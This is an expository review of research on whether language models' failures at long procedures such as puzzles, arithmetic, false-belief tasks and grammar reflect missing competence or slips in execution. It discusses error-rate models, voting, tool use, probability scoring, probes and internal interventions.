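This result shows that language models can carry out long procedures reliably in at least one setup. It is also evidence about the failures at eight disks, because with an error rate of one in a thousand, even a system without voting would complete the 255 moves about 77% of the time. So voting isn't the main reason this system did better than Su and colleagues' models, which got stuck in loops even though a program tracked the disks for them. Those models received no strategy and kept a full record of their moves, while GPT-4.1-mini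 received a strategy and no record. The models were different too, so only a new experiment could establish which difference mattered. The simplest would add the two-sentence strategy to Su and colleagues' setup and change nothing else.

In the million-step experiment, the researchers and their software supplied the strategy, divided the work into steps and kept track of progress, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could have done these things itself. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to isolate execution from what they call insight. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that in most real work nobody knows the right division into steps beforehand.

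The researchers mention that models most often suggested this same strategy when given none. If so, providing it added little new information, though repeating it in every call may still have kept the models from drifting away from it.

### Steps that voting can't fix

*LEAD* also supplied the strategy and gave each move its own call, but it tested this approach on Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places, as well as the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were rare and spread fairly evenly over the moves. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them.

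Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, then by the formula the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% when it needs a lead of ten. One such step is enough to ruin the solution, and the next call receives only the resulting position, with no record that would reveal the mistake.

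The models failed because they miscopied the board. They usually chose a good move but then left one checker out of a long row of identical letters or added one too many. When the researchers chose the move and had o4-mini vote only on how to carry it out, it did about as well as when it also had to choose the move, so choosing moves was not the obstacle. *LEAD* suggests numbering the checkers to make the rows easier to copy, but leaves this for later work. If numbering eliminated the errors, the original failure would have had very little to do with reasoning about the puzzle.

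*LEAD* did test one remedy, which was to give the model slightly more to do. When the first answers for a move disagreed, the system asked for the next eight moves instead of one. It also asked for eight moves starting from the previous position, kept only the answers that agreed with the move already made, and voted on the whole set. With 12 checkers on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose to 56%, from 16% with ordinary voting. A 168-move solution took about 5.6 million tokens.

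GPT-5.2's results with 15 checkers on each side help explain why this works. The model carried out its hardest step correctly only half the time when a call began with that step, 74% of the time when the call began one move earlier, and every time when the call began two moves earlier. A researcher who tested only the isolated step might conclude that the model couldn't do it. Isolating a step removes the burden of a long record but can also remove context the model uses to get the step right.

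### Letting the model run a program

Tools can do more of the work than a vote or a reminder of the disks' positions. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that models in the Apple study reasoned soundly but failed at execution because they couldn't use tools. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini on the river-crossing puzzle. Without tools, it failed with five pairs of people and a boat for three, and in some attempts it called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could write and run Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four.

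GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model, was given the same tool. GPT-4o and o4-mini both solved the smaller puzzles by writing a program that searched through the possible positions. With 20 pairs, GPT-4o ruled out a complete search as too slow, used a plausible but faulty plan instead and produced an invalid list of crossings. o4-mini's first plan was also faulty, but the model simulated it and, when it failed, replaced it with one that worked.

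Both models had Python and only one succeeded, so the tool alone didn't solve the large puzzle. But the evidence is a few chat transcripts, and GPT-4o might have succeeded on another attempt. It's also doubtful that execution errors explain the failure with five pairs, because the model declared a solvable puzzle impossible and so had no solution to carry out. The program then found the solution by trying the possibilities, and that search is a large part of what the puzzle was supposed to test.

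### When the help does the reasoning

The main objection to all of these experiments is that any system can succeed with enough help, and at some point the helper has done the reasoning. Suppose a teacher is helping the woman who is multiplying two ten-digit numbers. If he gives her paper, she still does the multiplication herself. If he tells her which two digits to multiply next, where to write the result and what to carry, even someone who had never learned long multiplication could get the right answer.

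One test is to give the same help to a system known to lack the procedure. If that system also succeeds, success with this help is no evidence that the original system had the procedure. If it fails, the help wasn't enough by itself, and the original system must have contributed something the other one lacked.

A player who chooses legal moves at random is a convenient system of this kind for the Tower of Hanoi. If a program tracks the disks and blocks illegal moves, this player needs an average of about 142 moves to solve the three-disk puzzle, which can be solved in seven, and more than half a million to solve the eight-disk puzzle. Solving three disks in 150 moves with this help is therefore no evidence of a model's competence, but solving eight disks in 300 moves is strong evidence. Su and colleagues compared their models with a random player to measure how similar the choices were, but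 did not measure how far the random player could get with the same help.

The random player is too weak a comparison for the million-step system, because it can't read the strategy. A fairer comparison would be a person who has never seen the puzzle, or a model that reads well but wasn't trained on it. Either could probably follow the two-sentence strategy for one move. If so, the million-step result is evidence of careful instruction-following, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini had its own method for the puzzle.

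Khan and colleagues' comparison of two models resembles this test but differs from it because the only evidence that GPT-4o lacked a method for 20 pairs is that it failed. A better design would choose the comparison system on grounds other than its failure, for instance by training a small model on programming data that excludes every puzzle of this type.

Researchers can also give a model bad advice. The strategy in Meyerson and colleagues' prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, anyone who follows it exactly will build the tower on the wrong peg. A model that detects the error and reverses the direction must have knowledge of the puzzle that the prompt didn't contain. A model that follows the bad strategy to the end may lack that knowledge or may just be following the prompt, so only a correction would be informative.

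Some kinds of help contain no new information. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes agents that stop acting on facts from earlier in a long task, such as a requirement or the reason a previous attempt failed. A second program keeps notes on these facts and decides when to remind the agent of one, and the agent then does better. Since the facts came from the agent's own task, the improvement suggests that the agent could use them but wasn't doing so at the right time. However, the program does choose which facts to mention and when, so a fair control would give the agent the same number of reminders at random moments.

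These experiments are most convincing when the help a model receives is material it produced itself. A researcher could ask a model to write down a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and a way to divide the work, then have software copy that text into every later call. If this system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, the method would have come from the model rather than the researchers, although the software would still be keeping the records.

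Meyerson and colleagues took a step in this direction with multiplication. They told GPT-4.1-mini to split each problem into two simpler ones and state how to combine the answers, but the model chose the split and did the arithmetic itself. The model then split the smaller problems the same way, up to a fixed depth, and the system chose every split, answer and combination by vote. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, far more than the model solved in a single call.

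## What the pattern of errors reveals about their cause

A researcher who can't rerun a model with extra help can still study the mistakes it has already made. Useful evidence includes how fast success falls as problems get longer, where in a solution the errors occur, and whether they recur when the model retries the same problem.

### A constant rate of slips

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened on the steps before. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps right with probability p^t. At the horizon length H, this has fallen to one half, so p^H = 0.5, and taking logarithms gives:

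H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon length |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

When slips are rare, H, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The horizon is much shorter for a user who needs a higher chance of success. A model that is 99.9% accurate per step has an H of about 690 steps, but it can complete only about ten steps with a 99% chance of making no errors.

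Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula and state its two assumptions, that accuracy per step stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Their own running-sum experiment violated the first, since accuracy per step fell as the conversation went on. The formula is still a useful baseline because it describes a system that has a sound method and only occasionally makes mistakes in applying it.

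Such a system can seem to collapse. Suppose it solves the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi half the time, which requires about 99.73% accuracy per move. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.4% |
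| 12 | 4,095 | Less than 0.01% |

A system with the same chance of error on every move can still show a sudden drop in success as disks are added. In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers and none with nine disks. A constant error rate per move that gives 18.2% success at eight disks gives about 3% at nine, and 25 attempts would then all fail about 43% of the time. The drop to zero is therefore weak evidence that anything changed between eight disks and nine.

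*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) interprets such drops differently. It tested six models on nine puzzles and argues that a model that reasons by an algorithm should get worse gradually, while abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But the paper also gives the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi as p^(2^n − 1), where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of disks. For any p below 1, this drops abruptly as n grows. The paper also defines the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, but every curve that goes from near 100% to near zero has such a point, even if it falls gradually.

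A sudden drop in accuracy is more informative in puzzles whose solutions grow slowly. If a model solves half of its 30-block puzzles in Blocks World and makes errors at a constant rate, it should solve about 49% with 31 blocks and 25% with 60. A drop from half to zero between 30 and 31 blocks would need some other explanation.

### The same steps in a longer problem

A constant failure rate has also been a popular description of performance on real tasks, which are messier than puzzles. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, measuring each task's length by the time it takes a human. If an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded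 half the time on 59-minute tasks, so it should have succeeded 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate of the task length for 80% success was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

In early 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute goes down as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his earlier paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 100 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 72% of ten-minute tasks and 25% of hundred-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate fitted to the first figure would predict 4% for the second, so someone who assumed one might conclude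 that the agent gets more reliable as it works. But its failure rate is constant within each task, and nearly all of the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

A researcher has to check the individual steps to find out what happens inside a task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists, and asked it to repeatedly multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. If the slip rate were constant, the model should get those shared steps right equally often in both versions. In the first experiment, it got all 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one.

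The step being carried out doesn't by itself determine the error rate. In a repetition with the model's recommended settings, the model made an error in steps 19 to 24 on 1.8% of the short problems that were correct through step 18, and on 13.4% of the long ones. Most of the difference came from the length of the lists. When Zhao supplied 48 entries but asked for only 24 results, accuracy on those results was 11.5 percentage points lower than with 24 entries, even though the extra entries were irrelevant and added only 144 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got worse in the same way between 48 and 96 steps, but the longer lists accounted for only about half of its decline.

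Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value. The error rate fell back to that of a short problem. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't missing a procedure, because it could do the same steps on their own. Many of its wrong values also matched what it would have got by reading an entry one or two places away from the right one. Some of these matches were coincidences, since the values were single digits and entries five or six places away matched 402 of the 1,066 errors. But the nearby entries matched 727, so misreading the lists probably caused many of the errors.

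### Noise that builds up to a threshold

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli propose a mechanism that would produce this kind of interference. When a model does addition or solves the Tower of Hanoi, the right next token depends on a handful of earlier ones, such as one digit from each number and a carry. Attention should give the other tokens no weight, but Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it gives each a little. Longer problems have more irrelevant tokens, and their contributions add up to an error in the list of numbers from which the model picks its next token. If the error is small, the model still picks the right token because it remains the closest match, but once the error passes a threshold, the model picks a wrong one.

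Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable parameters, q and r. The first, q, is the number of directions in which the error can plausibly push the output, which they interpret as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The second, r, measures the noise that each token adds, relative to the threshold. Let c be the length of the problem and τ the threshold, and let the largest error during an answer have q components, each normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σc. Then r = qσ²/τ².

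With q = 2 this is like throwing darts. The throws scatter around the center, and the scatter grows in proportion to the player's distance from the board, while the board stays the same size. The chance of hitting the board is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−τ²/(2σ²c²)) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this with independent slips, choosing r (about 0.000144) and p so that both give 50% at 100 steps.

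| Steps | Independent slips | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Accumulating noise leaves accuracy almost perfect for longer and then makes it fall faster, which looks even more like a collapse. At great lengths the order reverses, because independent slips halve the success rate with every further hundred steps, whereas the noise formula falls more slowly. For any q, the formula is

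accuracy = γ(q/2, y) / Γ(q/2), with y = q/(2rc^(2α)).

Here γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The exponent α describes how the noise adds up, and is 1 if the errors from different tokens are in the same direction, as in the darts example, and ½ if they are unrelated and partly cancel. When c is large, y is small, so e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole range and the integral is close to y^(q/2) divided by q/2. Since y is proportional to c^(−2α), accuracy falls as c^(−αq). With α = 1 and q = 2, doubling the length of a long problem divides accuracy by about four, as the last two rows of the table show.

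### How well the noise formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with about 200,000 prompts and usually 200 attempts at each length. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- the repeated multiply-and-add problem that Zhao later adapted
- choosing the numbers with the largest sum from a list, with no two of them adjacent
- the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi
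- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
- addition in binary
- multiplying 7,869 by a longer and longer number

The formula fitted nearly all of the 24 combinations of task and model well. Assuming independent errors reportedly gave a poor fit, but no figures are given for the comparison, and a formula with two adjustable parameters has an advantage over one with a single parameter. The formula also deviated systematically from some results. For example, its predictions were too high for Gemini 2.5 Flash when reversing short lists.

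On the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt included an explicit rule for every move, the fitted parameters imply a 50% chance of a flawless answer at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 for Flash and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. The same parameters would give DeepSeek-R1 about a 0.2% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks, but it succeeded 18.2% of the time in Apple's tests. Apple's prompt differed from this one, whose shuffled disk labels may have made each move harder or kept the model from using memorized solutions. In either case, r and q depend on the prompt as well as the model.

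The formula failed outright for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair and carry. Accuracy then followed the formula. If they are right, the erratic curve was a sign that the model was mixing methods, since a single method would have produced a smooth curve. However, they inferred the switching from the scores, and reading the model's working at several lengths would be a more direct check.

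### What a smooth curve can establish

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi comes from small random errors accumulating, not from a failure of reasoning. The smooth decline in accuracy favors this explanation. If a model had a method that worked only up to some size, we'd expect accuracy to stay high up to that size and then drop sharply. No such drop appeared, even though the lengths tested ran well past the point where most answers were wrong.

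The mechanism behind the slips is much less certain than the slips themselves. The formula fits about equally well with α = ½ as with α = 1, so we can't determine from the curves whether the noise from different tokens pushes the same way. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret, but some of those are odd too. On the multiply-and-add task, q is 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for Pro, although the same wrong answers were available to all three. For Pro's addition by the prescribed method, q is 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions. Raju and Netrapalli chose the normal distribution for simplicity and acknowledge that a different one would change the curve.

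A better test of the mechanism is whether a remedy based on it works. If the model makes errors because it attends to the wrong digits, labeling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. By the fitted parameters, the length of the longer number at which Flash had even odds of a correct answer rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. This supports their account, but they also had Flash write out many more intermediate results and told it to check its conversions carefully, and either could have helped without any change in attention. A fairer control would ask for the same steps and checks without the labels.

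A smooth curve doesn't guarantee that the procedure is right. A program could add numbers column by column but fail to pass the carry on whenever an incoming carry turns a column's nine into a ten. It would get 247 + 156 = 303 instead of 403. With random digits, 45% of columns produce a carry and 10% of columns add up to nine, so the fault affects about 4.5% of neighboring pairs of columns. The program would get about 65% of ten-digit sums right, 40% with twenty digits and 15% with forty. From there on, every extra digit would multiply its success rate by 0.953, exactly as independent slips would. No amount of fitting could distinguish this program, which follows a wrong rule perfectly, from one that makes random slips in following the right rule.

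### Slips and wrong rules

Running the same sums again would distinguish the two programs, because the faulty one would repeat the same wrong answers, while the careless one would fail on different sums each time.

Statisticians describe this difference with bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A system that always answers 90 has the same average squared error, 100, as one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. The first system's error is all bias, the squared distance between its average answer and the right one, while the second's is all variance, the scatter of its answers around their average.

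In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured bias and variance in the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, mostly by asking each question at least 30 times. On science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts.

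Scattered errors on long problems could come from slips that accumulate as a model follows a procedure, or from guessing. If the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one, the model is doing something that leads toward it. Otherwise, the scatter is no evidence of a procedure.

Errors that depend on a problem's content, like those of the faulty adding program, may be a sign that a model lacks a procedure. The program fails on 247 + 156, where a carry reaches a column that sums to nine, but it correctly adds two hundred-digit numbers when this never happens. A model that has the right rule but sometimes slips should instead get nearly all short sums right and many long ones wrong. Someone who suspects a particular wrong rule can use it to predict the wrong answers digit by digit, and random slips would hardly ever match those predictions.

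Another sign is that a model goes wrong the first time a solution requires something new. In a pilot with 44 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, Zhao found that 68 of 148 first errors fell on move 32, where the model misapplied the rule. A constant slip rate would have put only three or four there. In the shortest solution, the sixth disk first moves on move 32, so the model may have been extending a pattern from the smaller disks. But many attempts got past that move, which wouldn't happen if the model had no rule for the sixth disk. Errors can also cluster for a mundane reason, such as the miscopied rows of checkers in *LEAD*.

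### An earlier reading of the same kind of evidence

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the idea that language models match patterns instead of following procedures. At the time, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%, and both got almost none of the larger ones right. Two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an even chance of correctly multiplying a four-digit number by a twelve-digit one, according to Raju and Netrapalli's fit. The 2023 scores are therefore out of date, but the paper's way of analyzing errors is still useful.

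Dziri and colleagues laid out each calculation as a graph in which every partial result depends on earlier ones, and checked each result in the model's written working. A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct calculation on inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They took this to mean that models can do single steps but can't compose them into a solution. Accumulated slips explain this pattern at least as well, because one wrong digit early on makes every result that depends on it wrong, even if the model does the remaining steps correctly.

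Two of their other findings are hard to explain by slips. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and separately on worked solutions. In both cases it became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. If a system makes slips independently and gets 99% of problems with nine single-digit products right, it should get about 98% of those with sixteen right. A fall to near zero suggests a method tied to particular sizes.

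In multiplications of four digits by two, a size left out of training in that experiment, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error. Those errors should have made the answers wrong, so the model must have got many of them in some other way that the written steps didn't record, perhaps from memory. Most researchers score only final answers, and would have counted all of these as successes.

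Dziri and colleagues also proved that success falls toward a low limit as the number of steps grows, at an exponential rate, and suggested that this may be an inherent limit of transformers. The proof applies to anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a person multiplying on paper, as they partly acknowledge. It also depends on mistakes being nearly impossible to undo. Let e be the chance of spoiling a correct intermediate value at each step, and d the chance of repairing a wrong one. The probability s that the current value is correct then changes from one step to the next as follows:

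new s = (1 − e) × s + d × (1 − s)

The chance that the model has the correct value settles at d/(d + e), where d is the chance of repairing a wrong value at each step and e is the chance of spoiling a correct one. If repairs almost never happen, this is close to zero. But a model that spoils a correct value on 1% of steps and repairs a wrong one on 10% has the correct value about 91% of the time, however long the problem is. Reasoning models often go back over their work, so when only the final value counts, a success rate that levels off as problems get longer would be a sign that the checking works.

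## Evidence from output probabilities and internal states

Written answers can't show what a model computed but didn't write. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, yet answer wrongly when asked which sentence is better. A researcher with access to the model can read the probabilities directly, examine its internal activity, or change that activity and see how the answer changes.

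### Comparing the probabilities of possible answers

A researcher can give a model "The archer released the" and compare the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word. To compare whole sentences, she multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each, with each token's probability conditioned on the tokens before it. The two sentences usually differ in a single word, which keeps their length and most of their vocabulary the same. The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, even if it would normally have written something else.

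Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's output probabilities with asking the model outright. They gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, tasks such as predicting a word or picking the grammatical sentence. Reading the probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison. The models' answers agreed less closely with the probabilities as the questions became less like plain text to continue.

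Hu and Levy suggested that if models have both competence and performance, output probabilities are a natural place to look for competence and answers to questions are a natural place to look for performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's failures are always failures of competence, because "further time and resources are of no use" to it. Hu and Levy's results are good evidence against reading every failure that way. But a model also produces sentence probabilities under particular conditions, so comparing them is still a test of performance, though it removes the need to understand a question. For a long calculation, the comparison can mislead, because the probabilities before a model has written any working don't show what it would answer afterward.

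Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the form of a test hurts weaker models more, as it does young children. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights on four kinds of task, each in a more and a less demanding form. In number puzzles, for example, the more demanding form required a model to write the missing digits, while the other only required it to give them a higher probability than the other options. Models generally did better in the less demanding form, and on three of the four tasks the gap was significantly smaller in larger models. So if a small model fails a written test that a large one passes, part of the difference may come from the demands of the test's form.

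On the fourth task, offering options made the small models look better than they were. The task used trick problems such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Large models strongly favored the tempting answer. Small models slightly favored the right answer over the tempting one, but favored other, odd answers much more. Comparing only the right and tempting answers would therefore rank small models above large ones, even though the small models weren't solving the problems.

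### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can be wrong by telling them stories in which someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 versions of such stories to 17 open models. In half of the stories, the character is away when the object moves and so has a false belief about where it is, while in the other half the character watches the move. The last sentence stops just before the location, as in "X thinks the book is in the" or "X goes to get the book from the". The researchers compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the original location and the new one.

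The table is based on their results for four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, before its training as a chatbot. It shows how often each size favored the original location, which is the right answer only if the character was away. Each figure comes from 48 stories.

| Weights | "Goes", away | "Goes", watching | "Thinks", away | "Thinks", watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
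| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

People answer about 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, and a researcher who tested only false beliefs and always used "thinks" would rate the 13-billion-parameter model above them. But that model also favored the original location in 81% of the stories where the character had watched the move and so knew the new location, which suggests that most of its success comes from the word "thinks". People often use "thinks" for beliefs they don't share, and a model can learn that pattern from text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 open models, reports that the word biases human readers in the same direction.

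Kouwenhoven and colleagues would credit a model with understanding beliefs only if it did well in every version. That is a sensible standard for reliability, but it hides the improvement in larger models. The gap between "away" and "watching", averaged over the two wordings, grows from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 15, 28 and 46 in the larger ones. The larger the model, the more its answers depended on what the character had seen, although a bias toward one location made many of them wrong.

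Scoring a model by its output probabilities instead of its written answers doesn't always raise the score much. On an earlier version of this test, GPT-3 got about 74.5% right when scored by probabilities and 73.4% when scored by written answers, according to *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022).

### Training a classifier on internal activity

Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, without changing the model's weights.

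He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained probes on Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using sentence pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On syntax, the probes scored 97%. The models scored 56.1%, barely above guessing, when asked which sentence was better, and comparing the probabilities they gave each sentence produced results in between. Scores were lower on meaning, where the models had to distinguish "A whisk adds air to a mixture" from the same sentence about a cup. Training the models as chatbots improved their answers about grammar but hardly changed the probes' scores. We would expect this if the training taught them to report information they already had.

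He and colleagues propose that probes could serve as "a reliable ground truth" for competence. This claim is too strong, because the probes learned each task from labeled examples while the models answered questions without any examples. As a control, the researchers replaced each sentence's internal numbers with random ones. But random numbers carry no information about a sentence the probe hasn't seen, so these probes could hardly do better than guessing. A stricter control would use the internal numbers of an untrained model, since a classifier might manage some of the tasks just from which words occur together.

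A probe can also predict a value that the model never computes. Suppose one of a model's internal numbers is proportional to the first number in a sum, and another to the second. A probe trained to predict the total can succeed by adding the two itself, even though nothing in the model adds them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that being able to read information from a model doesn't show that changing that information would change the output.

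Failed probes are hard to interpret too. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover which words are grammatically linked, then tested them on center-embedded sentences. Accuracy fell as the nesting increased from one level to three, even for the innermost subject and verb, which are adjacent. The models may represent deep nesting poorly, or the probes may have missed structure that was there, because they were trained on blogs and other web text, where center-embedded sentences are rare.

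### Changing the activity

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by altering that information inside the model and checking whether the output changes to match. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. When researchers edited this internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

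Kouwenhoven and colleagues similarly tested the effect of "thinks". They measured how the activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chatbot differed between the "thinks" and "goes" versions of other stories, then added that difference to the model's activity while it processed a "goes" version. Accuracy rose in stories where the character had been away and fell in stories where the character had watched, as expected if the model's response to "thinks" causes the bias.

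In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several successive steps in how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They mapped the likely steps using a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, then tested the map on the model itself. When they suppressed the activity that represented Texas and switched on the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had therefore worked out the state as a step towards the capital, although a more direct association also contributed. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases were selected from the successes.

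### How one model adds months

Researchers disagree about whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by many partial rules, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites studies on both sides. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which a model uses a bit of both. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" When the interval was no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

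To find the month six months after August, the model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and converted 14 to February, rather than counting six places around the cycle of months. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one question into another. The model tended to answer 14 when they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, and February when they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months. Copying from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so at that point the model hadn't yet converted the sum to a month.

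The researchers used the same technique to locate the cause of many failures. For example, the model gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, which is June (10 + 20 = 30, and 30 − 24 = 6). When the researchers copied activity from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum came out 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. The written answers alone could not have shown which step failed.

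The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, carried out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, so the addition is general across subjects. These neurons fall into groups that each track where the sum lies in a repeating cycle. For example, one group tracks whether the sum is odd or even, and another tracks its remainder after division by 5. Each group looks like a partial rule by itself, but together they can determine the answer. If the sum is 14, it is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so its last digit must be 4. Groups with longer cycles help distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

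*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarizes an earlier argument that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", with single neurons that detect, for example, whether a result is a multiple of 5. Such neurons could be parts of a general method if the model combines what they detect in the right way, and this possibility may narrow the disagreement.

The evidence supports a real procedure for adding small numbers in one go, but it gives no reason to expect that the same neurons could add ten-digit numbers. In the plain sums, neither number exceeded 100, and copied activity sometimes made the model answer 114 instead of 14, perhaps because calculations with months don't require a hundreds digit. The conversion step is weaker still, since the model couldn't reliably find remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24 even when the researchers asked for them directly.

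### Stating a rule and carrying it out

Llama often had the right sum but couldn't express it as a month. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes models that state a rule perfectly and then misapply it. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger. But when asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right.

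Zhang blames the way models are built and trained. A model's representation of "9.11" blends its uses as a number, a date and a software version. Zhang argues that a model's layers can't carry out exact symbolic operations through their weights alone, so they piece together familiar patterns. In training, models learn to predict both explanations of a procedure and examples of someone following it, but nothing connects the two. Zhang expects the gap to persist in models of every family and size unless their architecture changes.

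The decimal example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. While explaining the method, Claude used the same two numbers as an example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. It could apply the rule, but didn't when the question didn't ask for the method.

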